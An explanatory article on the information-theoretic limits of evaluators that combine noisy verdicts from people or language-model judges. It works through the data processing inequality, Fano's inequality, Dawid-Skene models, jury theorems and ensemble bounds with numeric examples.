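# Information-theoretic limits on evaluators that combine noisy judgements

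## What is being limited when noisy judgements are combined?

A company that needs labelled photographs pays several strangers to label each one, because it has no other record of what the photographs show. A laboratory that wants to know how often its chatbot answers wrongly asks other language models to grade the answers. Both then need a rule for combining fallible judgements into one result. Information theory, a branch of mathematics that has grown since 1948 out of the study of storing and transmitting data, sets a limit on how accurate that result can be under any possible rule.

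Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, describe such limits as benchmarks that show when a method is already so close to the limit that improving it further would gain little. For a panel of judges whose votes are already combined that well, finding better judges, or more of them, is a better use of effort than refining how the votes are counted.

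### One question and several judges

Suppose somebody must decide whether a student's exam answer is correct, and the odds are even before anyone reads it. Whether the answer is correct is the target, Y. A judge is a person or model that gives a fallible verdict, J, on the target. In this example, every judge is right 80% of the time, whether or not the answer is correct. The aggregator is the rule that combines several verdicts into one, such as majority vote. The judges and aggregator together form the evaluator, which produces a final verdict, Ŷ.

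Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, use nearly the same set-up for panels of language models. They turn multiple-choice medical questions into yes/no questions by asking whether each candidate answer is correct, and they assume that true and false statements are equally common. In their illustration, they list an accuracy of 80% for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, so the example is close to a real judge of that period.

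The whole arrangement forms a chain:

Y → J → Ŷ

With several judges, J stands for all their verdicts together. The arrows represent the assumption that the aggregator sees only the verdicts, so Ŷ depends on the truth only through J. An aggregator that also reads the student's answer and forms its own opinion is acting as another judge, and that opinion belongs in J. The chain implies the data processing inequality, so nothing computed from the verdicts alone carries more information about the target than the verdicts do.

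### How much does one verdict tell?

To make "more information" precise, one needs a measure of uncertainty. Entropy is that measure, and its unit is the bit:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

The sum runs over the possible values of the target. For a yes/no target with probability p of "yes", the formula reduces to the binary entropy function, h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p). This is highest at even odds, where h(0.5) = 1 bit. If 90% of students got this question right, the uncertainty before looking would be 0.469 bits, and if everybody got it right, it would be zero.

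A verdict changes the odds. When an 80% judge calls the answer correct, the chance that it is correct rises from 50% to 80%, and when the judge calls it incorrect the chance falls to 20%. Conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains after the verdict, averaged over the verdicts that might come:

H(Y|J) = Σ P(J = j) H(Y | J = j)

Both verdicts leave the same uncertainty here, so the average is simply h(0.2) = 0.2 × 2.322 + 0.8 × 0.322 = 0.722 bits. Mutual information is the difference between the uncertainty before and after:

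I(Y;J) = H(Y) − H(Y|J) = 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits

A judge who is right 80% of the time supplies 0.278 of the one bit needed to settle the question. The share of correct verdicts isn't the amount of information, since a coin toss is right half the time and supplies none. The 80% judge falls 0.722 bits short on each item because the judge doesn't identify which verdicts are mistakes. A judge who is right 90% of the time supplies 0.531 bits, and even one who is right 99% of the time supplies only 0.919. A judge who is wrong 80% of the time also supplies 0.278 bits, because anyone who knows about the habit can reverse the verdicts.

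The remaining 0.722 bits matter because of Fano's inequality, which converts remaining uncertainty into a minimum rate of error.

### Why a judge counts as a noisy channel

Engineers describe a communication channel by the probability of each possible output symbol given each input symbol. The same description can apply to a judge. In the exam example, the truth is the input, the verdict is the output, and whatever makes the judge err (ignorance, haste, a misread line) is the noise. The 80% judge is a binary symmetric channel, which flips its input with a fixed probability, here 0.2. Turkmen and colleagues treat each language model this way when the models err independently.

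The analogy is imperfect because an engineer chooses how to encode a message before sending it, and a good code can make errors very rare even on a bad line. No one encodes the truth of an exam answer before it reaches the judge, so the evaluator can only ask again or ask somebody else.

In 1956 George Miller reviewed experiments that had treated people as communication channels. In some, listeners heard a tone and had to say which of several possible tones it was. They never confused two or three tones, but made frequent mistakes with five or more. As the number of tones rose from 2 to 14, the information in the stimulus rose from 1 bit to 3.8 bits, but the information transmitted in the responses levelled off at about 2.5 bits, which is equivalent to telling roughly six tones apart without error. The corresponding figures were 2.3 bits for loudness, 1.9 for the saltiness of water, and 3.25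 for the position of a pointer between two marks.

Miller's figure of 2.5 bits applies to stimuli that vary in only one respect. Listeners transmitted 7.2 bits when tones varied in six respects at once, so 2.5 bits is not a ceiling on human judgement in general. A capacity of 2.5 bits also doesn't help much with the exam answer. The question there holds a single bit, and a judge who doesn't know the subject will convey only a fraction of it, however many tones he can tell apart. The method of these experiments does carry over. The experimenter knows the truth, records the responses and computes how much information the responses contain about the truth.

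### Tables of error rates and the Dawid-Skene model

An accuracy figure such as 80% doesn't show which kinds of mistakes a judge makes, and two judges with the same accuracy can differ greatly in this respect. A table of error rates, also known as a confusion matrix, gives this detail by listing P(J = h | Y = g), the chance of verdict h when the truth is g.

| Judge | Approves a correct answer | Approves an incorrect answer | Right overall | Information |
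|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed | 80% | 20% | 80% | 0.278 bits |
| Lenient | 95% | 35% | 80% | 0.324 bits |

The lenient judge supplies more information because it rarely rejects an answer, and 93% of the answers it rejects are incorrect. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't determine how much information a judge contributes.

With more than one judge, the tables are not enough. One also has to know how the mistakes go together. The simplest assumption is conditional independence, which means that once the target is fixed, one judge's mistake says nothing about another's:

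P(J₁, …, Jₘ | Y) = P(J₁ | Y) × … × P(Jₘ | Y)

Independent mistakes are easy to confuse with independent verdicts, but the verdicts of useful judges are correlated because they depend on the same truth. Two judges who are each right on 80% of items and make independent mistakes are both right on 64% of items and both wrong on 4%. They therefore agree on 68% of items, compared with 50% for two coin flips. The independence assumption concerns only how often they are both wrong, and it would fail if that happened on 12% of items instead of 4%.

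Combining the tables with conditional independence gives the Dawid-Skene model, the standard model for combining judges. Dawid and Skene (1979) developed it for errors in patient records in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. It lets a statistician estimate each observer's error rates even when the patient's true response is unknown. The documentation of Stan, a statistical programming language, describes it as a noisy-measurement model in which the "raters" can also be diagnostic tests.

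*Exact Exponent in Optimal Rates for Crowdsourcing* (Gao, Lu and Zhou, 2016) describes the general model, which has m workers, n items and k possible labels. Each worker has one confusion matrix, and the worker's label for an item is drawn at random using the probabilities in the row for that item's true label. With two labels and the same error rate in both directions, each worker's matrix reduces to one number, the probability p of being right. This special case is called the "one-coin model" because each worker behaves like a biased coin. The exam example is a one-coin model with p = 0.8 for everybody.

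The model ignores differences in difficulty between items with the same true label. Each worker's matrix is the same for all of them, so the model treats a trick question that fools the whole panel the same as an easy one. This is a strong assumption for language models that share training data, but it is a simple starting point because the best aggregator can then be written down exactly.

*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) gives a rule for combining verdicts from language-model judges, assuming even odds and one-coin errors. The rule counts a "yes" as +1 and a "no" as −1, multiplies each verdict by log(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability that the judge is right, and follows the sign of the sum. If all judges are right 80% of the time, their weights are equal and the rule is a majority vote, assuming an odd number of judges to avoid ties. If three judges are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the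 time, their weights in natural logarithms are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41, so the two weaker judges together can't outvote the stronger one. The weighted rule is then right 90% of the time, the same as the best judge alone, while a plain majority vote is right only 79% of the time.

The 10% error that remains under the weighted rule is the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any aggregator can achieve with the same verdicts, even if it knows the joint distribution of target and verdicts.

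### Three meanings of accuracy

So far, an accurate evaluator has meant one that judges a given item correctly. People also use "accurate" in two other senses, and the limits differ for each.

Gao and colleagues measure accuracy on individual items by the share that end up with the wrong label. This accuracy is limited by the verdicts on each item itself. If a student's answer has been marked by one judge who is right 80% of the time, and whose error rates are already known, then a thousand verdicts on other students' answers won't make the label on this one more accurate. Only more verdicts on the same answer, or a better judge, can help.

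Estimating how good a system is over many items is a different task, and in one way a much easier one. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) sets it out for a language model whose failure rate, θ, somebody wants to know. Experts can say for certain whether a response is a failure, but they are expensive, so they label only a small set. A judge model labels that small set too, and a much larger one besides. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the small set to estimate two numbers. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real failures that the judge flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of good responses that it flags by mistake. A simple formula then links the true failure rate to the one the judge reports:

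reported rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × θ

Suppose a judge flags 80% of failures and 20% of good responses, and the system fails 10% of the time. The judge will report a failure rate of 26%, but anyone who knows its two error rates can recover the true rate, (0.26 − 0.20) / 0.60 = 0.10. With 10,000 judged responses, the standard error of this estimate is about 0.7 percentage points. The judge is still unreliable on individual responses, because only 31% of those it flags are real failures.

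This kind of accuracy is limited mostly by how well the analyst knows the judge's error rates. If the judge flags 25% of good responses but the analyst believes the figure is 20%, the reported rate will be 30.5% and the analyst will conclude that the system fails 17.5% of the time. Judging more responses will make this estimate more precise but won't correct it. An error of five points is not unusual, because with 100 expert labels, 90 of them on good responses, the standard error of the false positive rate is about four points.

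Noisy judgements can also be combined to learn a general rule, as when a company trains a grading model on labels from people. The learner has to pick the right rule from many candidates. Scarlett and Cevher show that reliably identifying one of M hypotheses takes roughly log₂ M yes/no observations, so 1,024 candidate rules require about 10 error-free labels. If the labels come from a judge who is right 80% of the time, each carries at most 0.278 bits, and the number needed rises to about 36. Noise increases the number of labels needed, but it need not limit the accuracy of the learned rule. A learner that has found the right rule can apply it to new items without repeating the judge's 20% error, as long as the mistakes in the labels were random. If the judges instead approve every answer that sounds confident, the learner can't distinguish that habit from the rule, and more labels from the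 same judges won't help because they contain the same bias.

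## Why can no aggregator know more than the judgements tell it?

The data processing inequality holds whether an aggregator counts the verdicts, weights them or feeds them to a large neural network, and random numbers don't help it either. If the target Y affects an output T only through the verdicts J, so that Y → J → T is a chain, then

I(Y;T) ≤ I(Y;J)

T can be the evaluator's final verdict or anything computed on the way to it, such as a vote count or a written summary. J stands for all the verdicts together, so T can't carry more information than they carry jointly, but an aggregator can still be more accurate than every individual judge. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time.

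The bound is useful because its left-hand side is hard to work with. Scarlett and Cevher point out that the joint distribution of a target and its estimate depends on the algorithm and is usually very complicated. The right-hand side depends only on the target and the judges, so one calculation applies to every aggregator.

### Proof and the case of no loss

The proof needs one more quantity. Conditional mutual information, I(Y;J|T), is the amount by which J reduces uncertainty about Y for somebody who already knows T. It is never negative. The chain rule of information says that one can count the information in a pair in either order:

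I(Y;J,T) = I(Y;J) + I(Y;T|J)

I(Y;J,T) = I(Y;T) + I(Y;J|T)

The last term of the first line is zero, because T tells nothing new about the target to somebody who already has the verdicts. Setting the two lines equal leaves

I(Y;J) = I(Y;T) + I(Y;J|T)

and since the last term can't be negative, the inequality follows. This equation also gives the exact size of the loss. It is whatever the original verdicts could still teach somebody who holds only the summary.

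Equality holds when that term is zero, which means that any two sets of verdicts with the same summary imply the same odds on the target. Statisticians call such a summary sufficient. For three independent 80% judges, the number of "yes" votes is sufficient because it doesn't matter who cast them, and it carries the full 0.594 bits. The majority verdict isn't sufficient, because it is "yes" for both a 2–1 vote, which implies odds of 4 to 1, and a 3–0 vote, which implies 64 to 1. It carries only 0.518 bits.

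### The same limit for decisions

People who use an evaluator care more about its errors than about bits of information. David Blackwell, a statistician who worked on the comparison of experiments in the early 1950s, gave his name to a version of the limit that applies directly to decisions. No rule that uses only a summary of the verdicts has a lower Bayes error than the best rule that uses the verdicts themselves, because anyone who has the verdicts can compute the summary and apply any rule to it. The argument also works when some errors are worse than others, such as when approving a wrong answer is ten times as bad as rejecting a right one.

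Blackwell also proved the converse. If one source is at least as good as another for every prior and every loss function, then adding suitable noise to the first can reproduce the second. When neither source is a noisy copy of the other, the one that supplies more bits can lead to worse decisions. For example, a judge who knows the answer for certain on 40% of items and says "don't know" on the rest supplies 0.4 bits per item, against 0.278 for the ordinary 80% judge. But at even odds, somebody who must decide every item will be right 70% of the time with the first judge (40% known, plus half of the remaining 60%) and 80% of the time with the second.

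Losing information may also leave current decisions unchanged but make later ones less accurate. With three 80% judges, the majority verdict leads to the same decisions as the full count, so it has the same 10.4% error. Suppose a fourth judge is added, independent of the others and right 90% of the time. Somebody who kept the count can follow the first three judges when they are unanimous and the fourth when they are split, and will be right 94.4% of the time. Somebody who kept only the majority verdict can be right at most 90% of the time, by following the fourth judge.

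### Three judges of unequal quality

The earlier panel, whose judges are 90%, 60% and 60% accurate, shows both effects. The best rule is right 90% of the time, and majority vote is right 79.2% of the time. The table groups items by how the two weaker judges vote relative to the strong one.

| The two 60% judges | Share of items | Chance that the 90% judge is right | Uncertainty left |
|---|---|---|---|
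| Both agree with the 90% judge | 34% | 95.3% | 0.274 bits |
| One agrees, one disagrees | 48% | 90% | 0.469 bits |
| Both disagree | 18% | 80% | 0.722 bits |

Averaged over the three rows, 0.448 bits of uncertainty remain, so the panel provides 0.552 bits of information. The 90% judge alone provides 0.531 bits, so the two weaker judges together add only 0.021. Their judgements never change the best rule's verdict, because the strong judge is right four times out of five even when both weaker judges disagree with it.

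The majority verdict carries 0.262 bits, less than half of the information in the panel's three verdicts and about half of what the best judge's verdict carries alone. Blackwell's comparison assumes that a manager uses the best rule for the verdicts available. A manager who always uses majority voting would get better results from seeing only the best judge's verdict than from seeing all three.

The extra 0.021 bits still help show where mistakes are likely to be. The items in the bottom row make up 18% of the total but contain 36% of the strong judge's errors. If a teacher who never errs rechecked those items, the error rate would fall from 10% to 6.4%, whereas rechecking a random 18% would reduce it only to 8.2%. Extra information can therefore change which items are chosen for checking even when it changes none of the answers.

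### What happens when verdicts pass through several noisy steps?

The data processing inequality says that a further step can't add information, but not how much the step will lose. For noisy steps there is a stronger form. Polyanskiy and Wu (2015), in *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks*, survey bounds of the type

I(Y;T) ≤ η × I(Y;J)

where η is a number no greater than one that depends only on the noise between J and T. They credit the main example to Ahlswede and Gács, who published it in 1976. For a step that flips a yes/no verdict with probability e, η equals (1 − 2e)². At e = 0.1, at most 64% of the information survives, and at e = 0.5 none does.

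A judge who is right 80% of the time has an edge of 30 points over a coin toss. A step that flips one verdict in ten multiplies that edge by 0.8, leaving 24 points. The factor is squared for information because the information in a weak verdict is roughly proportional to the square of the edge, so it is multiplied by about 0.8² = 0.64.

Suppose a model marks a student's answer and is right 80% of the time. A second model condenses the marking into one line, and a third reads only that line and gives the final verdict. If the second and third models each flip the verdict at random on 10% of items, accuracy falls from 80% to 74% and then to 69.2%. Information falls from 0.278 bits to 0.173 and then to 0.109, just below the ceilings of 0.178 and 0.114 that the formula gives. More accurate verdicts lose a larger share of their information. A perfect verdict carries one bit, and one round of random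 10% flips reduces that to 0.531 bits.

These figures assume that only a "yes" or "no" passes from one step to the next. A digest that also reports the first judge's reasons or confidence can preserve more, and so can having two models separately condense the same verdict. If each model has a 10% chance of flipping the verdict, the ceiling for the pair rises to 1 − 0.36² = 87%. Polyanskiy and Wu get such bounds from a method that Evans and Schulman developed for circuits with noisy parts. The method treats each noisy step as open with probability η, and the ceiling is the probability that at least one path from source to output is open. Adding more copies raises the ceiling towards, but never above, 100% of the information in the first verdict.

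Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, applies this kind of loss to processes with many stages where inspectors test only the end product. The question there is whether an early stage went wrong. Emadi measures how far apart the outcomes of a good and a bad stage are with the χ²-divergence, which is zero when nobody could tell the two apart. Polyanskiy and Wu show that the worst-case shrinkage of this measure is the same η as for mutual information, so the 64% carries over. If the divergence is Δ² right after the stage, it is at most ηᵈ × Δ² after d further stages. The number of end tests needed to detect it grows at least as fast as 1/(ηᵈΔ²), and with n tests the furthest stage anyone can hope to judge lies about

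ln(nΔ²) / ln(1/η)

stages before the end. Emadi calls this distance the critical horizon. In his example a semiconductor line has 50 stages, Δ² is 0.2 and there are 10,000 test wafers. With η = 0.85 the horizon is about 47 stages, so the earliest stages are out of reach. With η = 0.64, the value for a 10% flip, it would be only 17. Doubling the number of wafers at η = 0.85 adds about four stages.

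Emadi's remedy is to inspect the line partway through. If losses are equal at every stage, evenly spaced inspections are best for the worst-placed stage, and one inspection at the midpoint of the 50-stage line puts every stage within 25 steps of a test. This is consistent with the data processing inequality because the midpoint inspection adds an observation that the end test didn't provide.

With η = 0.90, the horizon is 72 stages, and Emadi concludes that end testing is then enough. This conclusion is stronger than the general theorem, which gives only a necessary condition for detection, so a stage inside the horizon may still be undetectable. However, Emadi constructs cases where the bound is tight.

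Emadi also applies the formula to language models that reason in many steps but are scored only on the final answer. Trainers often use a second network to predict from a partial solution whether the answer will be right, and for early steps its predictions tend to settle near a constant. Emadi argues that the network can do no better when final scores carry so little information about early steps. The argument is plausible, but it depends on how fast real reasoning loses information. His main test of the decay used artificial ten-state chains that satisfy the assumptions by design, so it confirms the algebra but does not measure the rate for language models.

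### A jury that shares its evidence

In the chains above, one verdict passed through further steps. A jury has the same structure one level earlier, because jurors don't observe guilt or innocence. They observe what lawyers and witnesses present in the courtroom, and all of them observe the same thing. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, build a model on this fact:

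guilt or innocence → evidence → votes

The older model, which goes back to Condorcet, assumes that each juror's vote depends directly on the truth and that jurors make mistakes independently. A large enough jury of better-than-chance jurors is then as reliable as anyone likes. Dietrich and List consider a case where the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the crime scene and every juror finds it convincing. If ten jurors have voted wrongly, the evidence is probably misleading, and the eleventh juror will probably make the same mistake. So even if votes are independent given the evidence, they are not independent given only the truth.

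Dietrich and List's model separates noise in the evidence from noise in how jurors read it. For any body of evidence there is an ideal reading, which is the vote of a perfectly competent observer who sees the evidence but not the truth. In an earlier draft, *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence* (2002), they sketch how such an observer might vote. The observer starts from a prior probability of guilt, updates it on the evidence by Bayes' theorem, and votes "guilty" if the result passes a chosen threshold. Each real juror matches the ideal reading with a probability above one half. As the jury grows, the chance that the majority matches the ideal reading tends to one, so the chance that the majority is right tends to the probability that the evidence isn't misleading.

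Suppose the evidence points the wrong way in 10% of cases and each juror reads it ideally 80% of the time. A single juror is then right 74% of the time, three jurors 81.7% and eleven jurors 89.1%. No number of jurors can be right more than 90% of the time. Eleven jurors with the same individual accuracy of 74% but independent mistakes would be right 95.9% of the time.

Unanimity doesn't help much either. With even odds before the trial, three independent 80% jurors who all vote "guilty" imply a 98.5% probability of guilt. In the shared-evidence example, three unanimous jurors imply only 88.8%, and the figure approaches 90% as the jury grows. If "beyond reasonable doubt" means 95%, this court can never convict based on its jury's vote alone, however large the jury.

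By the data processing inequality, no voting rule can recover information about guilt that the evidence lacks, because the jurors' votes depend on guilt only through the evidence. Blackwell's comparison adds that, averaged over guilty and innocent defendants, no rule applied to the votes can make fewer errors than the best reading of the evidence. How much this limits accuracy depends on the task. A blurred photograph may not have enough detail to identify its subject, in which case asking more people to label it won't help. A complete mathematical proof contains everything needed to judge it, so any error comes from the readers. Readers can also share mistakes, which limits accuracy in a similar way even when the evidence is complete.

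### When the aggregator has a second source

Many real aggregators see more than the verdicts. Call the additional source S. The chain becomes Y → (J, S) → Ŷ, and the bound on the final verdict becomes

I(Y;J,S) = I(Y;J) + I(Y;S|J)

The aggregator can now have more information than the judges' verdicts provide. The second term is the size of this difference, which is the information S adds once the verdicts are known.

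An aggregator has information beyond the judgements if it reads the student's answer and spots a division by zero, or if it knows something about the judges and can see what kind of question was asked. Suppose one judge is right 95% of the time on arithmetic and 65% on history, and a second judge is the reverse, with equally many questions of each kind and independent mistakes within each subject. An aggregator that doesn't know the subject can't tell which judge to believe when they disagree, and it is right 80% of the time. If it knows the subject, it can follow the specialist and be right 95% of the time. The subject alone gives no information about whether the student's answer is correct, so I(Y;S) is zero here, and knowing the subject helps only by changing how the aggregator interprets the verdicts.

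Running a check is usually the strongest option. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) gives a formula for how much a check changes the odds that an answer is correct. If the check passes a correct answer with probability β and an incorrect one with probability α, a pass multiplies those odds by β/α. Suppose the 80% judge approves an answer, which puts the odds at 4 to 1. If a check passes 95% of correct answers and 10% of incorrect ones, a pass raises the odds to 38 to 1, or 97.4%, and a failure lowers the probability to 18%. On average, the judge and the check together supply 0.701 bits per item, compared with 0.278 from the judge alone.

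The formula assumes that the check's errors are independent of the judge's, both among correct answers and among incorrect ones. Without that independence, a check can be accurate by itself and still add nothing. If a second model passes exactly the answers that the first judge approved, right and wrong alike, then among approved answers β and α are both one, and the odds stay at 4 to 1. A unit test that executes a program, or a calculator that redoes the sum, will probably add more than another reader with the same training as the judge, even if that reader is more accurate by itself.

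## How does missing information become a minimum error rate?

Three independent judges who are each right 80% of the time supply 0.594 of the one bit needed to settle a yes/no question at even odds, so 0.406 bits of uncertainty remain. Fano's inequality converts this remaining uncertainty into a minimum error rate. Robert Fano derived it in the early 1950s while teaching a doctoral seminar at MIT and included it in his 1961 textbook.

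If an evaluator rarely errs, its verdicts leave little doubt about the truth. So if the judges' verdicts leave a lot of doubt, an evaluator that relies on them must err often.

### Proof with an error indicator

Suppose the target Y has M possible values and the evaluator's final verdict Ŷ is wrong with probability e. The proof, which is an exercise in *Quantum Shannon Theory* (2016), adds one variable, the error indicator E. It equals 1 when the verdict is wrong and 0 when it is right. By the chain rule, one can count the uncertainty about Y and E together in either order:

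H(Y,E|Ŷ) = H(Y|Ŷ) + H(E|Y,Ŷ)

H(Y,E|Ŷ) = H(E|Ŷ) + H(Y|E,Ŷ)

Anyone who knows both the truth and the verdict also knows whether the verdict is wrong, so H(E|Y,Ŷ) is zero. Setting the two lines equal leaves

H(Y|Ŷ) = H(E|Ŷ) + H(Y|E,Ŷ)

Both terms on the right have a ceiling. The uncertainty about E is h(e) before anyone sees the verdict, and seeing it can't raise that on average, so H(E|Ŷ) is at most h(e). As for H(Y|E,Ŷ), nothing is uncertain when the verdict is right, because Y then equals Ŷ. When the verdict is wrong, M − 1 values remain, and the uncertainty is at most log₂(M − 1) bits, which it reaches if they are equally likely. This happens with probability e, so

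H(Y|Ŷ) ≤ h(e) + e log₂(M − 1)

Scarlett and Cevher explain the formula in terms of two questions. Someone who has the verdict and wants the truth can first ask whether the verdict is right, and the answer resolves at most h(e) bits. They need to ask which of the other values is correct only if the verdict is wrong.

This version still depends on the particular evaluator, because Ŷ appears on the left. The data processing inequality removes that dependence. Since I(Y;Ŷ) is at most I(Y;J), the uncertainty left by the final verdict is at least the uncertainty left by the judges' verdicts, and therefore

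h(e) + e log₂(M − 1) ≥ H(Y|J)

The left-hand side grows with e until e reaches 1 − 1/M, the error rate of a blind guess among M equally likely answers. Therefore, no aggregator can have an error rate below the smallest e that satisfies the inequality.

The formula also works when the odds are uneven and when there are no judges. If 90% of students answered a question correctly, the uncertainty about each answer is 0.469 bits and the minimum error rate is 10%. A teacher who approves every answer without reading it has exactly that error rate.

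### Three judges and a yes/no question

For a yes/no question, M is 2, so log₂(M − 1) is zero and the inequality reduces to h(e) ≥ H(Y|J). With three independent 80% judges, h(e) must be at least 0.406, so e is at least 8.1%. The Bayes error is 10.4%, which makes this bound about two percentage points too low.

A matching upper bound shows how badly the best rule can do:

Bayes error ≤ H(Y|J) / 2

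According to *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing* (2017), this kind of upper bound goes back to Baladová, to Chu and Chueh, and to Hellman and Raviv. The proof is short for a yes/no question. If the verdicts leave the less likely answer with probability p, the best rule errs with probability p and the remaining uncertainty is h(p). Between p = 0 and p = 0.5, h(p) lies above the line 2p, so the error probability is at most half the uncertainty after any set of verdicts, and therefore also on average. For the three judges, the upper bound is 20.3%. It applies only to the best rule, since a bad one can be wrong every time.

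The gap between 8.1% and 10.4% comes from the data processing step. The majority verdict doesn't show whether the vote was split, so it leaves 0.482 bits of uncertainty instead of 0.406, and h(10.4%) is 0.482. For a yes/no question, Fano's floor equals the Bayes error only if the best rule is equally likely to be wrong after every set of verdicts.

The table compares the bounds with the Bayes error for panels from the earlier examples, all at even odds.

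| Verdicts | Uncertainty left | Fano's floor | Bayes error | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 80% judge | 0.722 bits | 20% | 20% | 36.1% |
| Three independent 80% judges | 0.406 bits | 8.1% | 10.4% | 20.3% |
| Judges right 90%, 60% and 60% | 0.448 bits | 9.4% | 10% | 22.4% |
| A judge who knows 40% of answers and otherwise says "don't know" | 0.600 bits | 14.6% | 30% | 30% |

A single judge who is right 80% of the time is equally unreliable on every item, so the error rate equals the lower bound. A judge who sometimes says "don't know" leaves either no doubt or complete doubt about each item, so the error rate equals the upper bound. A judge of the first kind who left the same 0.6 bits of uncertainty would be wrong only 14.6% of the time. Two evaluators with the same amount of information can therefore have error rates that differ by a factor of two.

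A lower floor is also no evidence that an evaluator has improved. In the panel with one strong judge, adding the two 60% judges lowers the floor from 10% to 9.4%, but the Bayes error stays at 10%. With many independent judges of equal quality, however, the floor and the Bayes error shrink together exponentially, at a rate called the error exponent.

### Ten possible answers

Now suppose a question has ten equally likely answers and the judges' verdicts supply 1.5 bits. The initial uncertainty is log₂ 10 = 3.322 bits, so 1.822 remain. The full form of the inequality becomes

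h(e) + 3.170 e ≥ 1.822

and gives a floor of about 29.8%. One has to solve it numerically, because e appears inside h(e) as well as outside it. Many papers avoid this by replacing h(e) with its largest possible value, one bit:

e ≥ (H(Y|J) − 1) / log₂(M − 1)

This weaker form gives 25.9%. A still simpler version has log₂ M in the denominator and gives 24.7%.

The weak form is useless for yes/no questions, such as whether a panel should approve or reject an answer. A yes/no target never holds more than one bit, so the numerator can't be positive, and the denominator, log₂(M − 1), is zero. Using log₂ M as the denominator avoids dividing by zero, but for the three 80% judges it gives a minimum error rate of −59%, which sets no limit, whereas the full form gives 8.1%.

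*Rethinking Fano's Inequality in Ensemble Learning* (Morishita, Morio and colleagues, 2022) traces the weak form to communication, where the target is a long message, M is enormous and one bit hardly matters. If 100 exam answers are treated as a single target with 2¹⁰⁰ possible values, three independent 80% judges leave 40.6 bits missing. The weak and full forms then both give a minimum error rate of roughly 40%, within about a tenth of a percentage point of each other. But this error rate is the chance of at least one mistake in the 100 answers, which is actually 99.998%. Applying the full form to one answer at a time is far more informative.

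With ten possible answers, the full form is exact if the best guess is equally reliable after every set of verdicts and, when that guess is wrong, the other nine answers are equally likely. A judge who names the right answer 70.2% of the time and otherwise picks one of the others at random meets both conditions, and his verdicts carry the 1.5 bits in the example.

Real mistakes are rarely spread so evenly across the wrong answers. Suppose the judge is still right 70.2% of the time, but whenever he is wrong, the correct answer is the option listed right after the one he chose. His verdict then narrows the answer to two candidates and leaves only 0.879 bits of uncertainty. Fano's floor falls to 11.5%, but the best rule still gets 29.8% of items wrong. For multiple-choice questions with one tempting wrong option, the floor can be much lower than the actual minimum error rate.

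The floor is also far too low for a judge who gives shortlists. Suppose he lists three candidates on 43% of items and four on the rest, always including the right one but giving no hint about which it is. He too supplies 1.5 bits, but somebody who must pick one answer will be wrong 71.4% of the time. This is the highest Bayes error possible with 1.5 bits, as given by Kovalevskij's upper bound, which *A New Approach of Deriving Bounds between Entropy and Error* (2013) describes as piecewise linear. For yes/no questions, the bound equals H(Y|J)/2. With ten answers, it is much tighter than H(Y|J)/2, which is 91.1% here and so exceeds the 90% error rate of a blind guess.

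All of these figures count a near miss as an error. That suits a multiple-choice question better than an essay mark, where a 7 instead of an 8 may be good enough. Braun and Pokutta (2015), in *An information diffusion Fano inequality*, prove a version that lets the user decide which pairs of truth and verdict are acceptable. It uses the largest and smallest chance that a fixed verdict is acceptable before anyone has judged the item. For ten equally likely marks, with one point either way allowed, these are 30% for a middle mark and 20% for a mark at the end of the scale. With 1.5 bits of information, allowing that one-point difference lowers the minimum error rate from 29.8% to 3.0%. An evaluator that is too unreliable for exact marks may therefore still be adequate for sorting essays into rough groups.

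### Separating what the judges know from what the rule loses

Fano's inequality with H(Y|J) applies to the best aggregator that anyone could build. Morishita and colleagues wanted to know why actual ensembles, which are groups of models whose outputs a rule combines, perform well or badly. Earlier work by Brown and by Zhou and Li had split the information in the models' outputs into two parts. Relevance is the sum of the information that each model supplies by itself, and redundancy is the part of this sum that counts the same information more than once. Morishita and colleagues add a third quantity, the combination loss:

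H(Y|Ŷ) − H(Y|J)

Combination loss is the information that the models' outputs contain and the final verdict doesn't. Subtracting redundancy and combination loss from relevance gives the "ensemble strength".

For the three 80% judges, relevance is 3 × 0.278 = 0.834 bits. Their mistakes are independent, but they often give the same correct answer, so redundancy subtracts 0.240 bits, leaving the panel's 0.594 bits. Majority voting loses another 0.076 bits, which makes the ensemble strength 0.518 bits.

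They trained small BERT-era language models on eight text classification tasks. They built groups of 15 models in four ways: changing only the random seed, varying the learning rate, training on different samples of the data, or mixing five types of model. They combined each group by majority vote or one of three trained rules, which made 16 systems. They compared how much each system reduced the error rate relative to the best single model with how much it reduced the lower bound. Averaged over the tasks, the correlation between the two reductions was 0.984 for their bound and −0.238 for the older one.

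The older bound was certain to do badly in this comparison because it ignores how a system combines its models. It gives the same value to a majority vote and a trained rule applied to the same 15 models. The new bound's high correlation is also less impressive than it looks, because the three parts of ensemble strength add up to I(Y;Ŷ), the information in the final verdict, which the team computed from the same test items as the error rate. For the three 80% judges, putting the combination loss into Fano's inequality raises the floor from 8.1% to exactly 10.4%, the final verdict's error rate e. They match only because the loss is calculated from h(e) and the inequality converts h(e) back to e. The correlation mainly confirms that final verdicts with more information about the truth contain fewer errors.

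Among the four groups of models, the mixed group of five model types did worst under majority voting, cutting the error rate by 6.5% of its original value. When a logistic regression learned how much weight to give each model, the same group did best of all 16 systems, with a reduction of 11.9%. The regression helped less for models that differed only in their random seed, raising the reduction from 9.6% to 10.1%. The mixed group contained strong and weak models, and the regression gave the strongest type more than twice the weight of the weakest.

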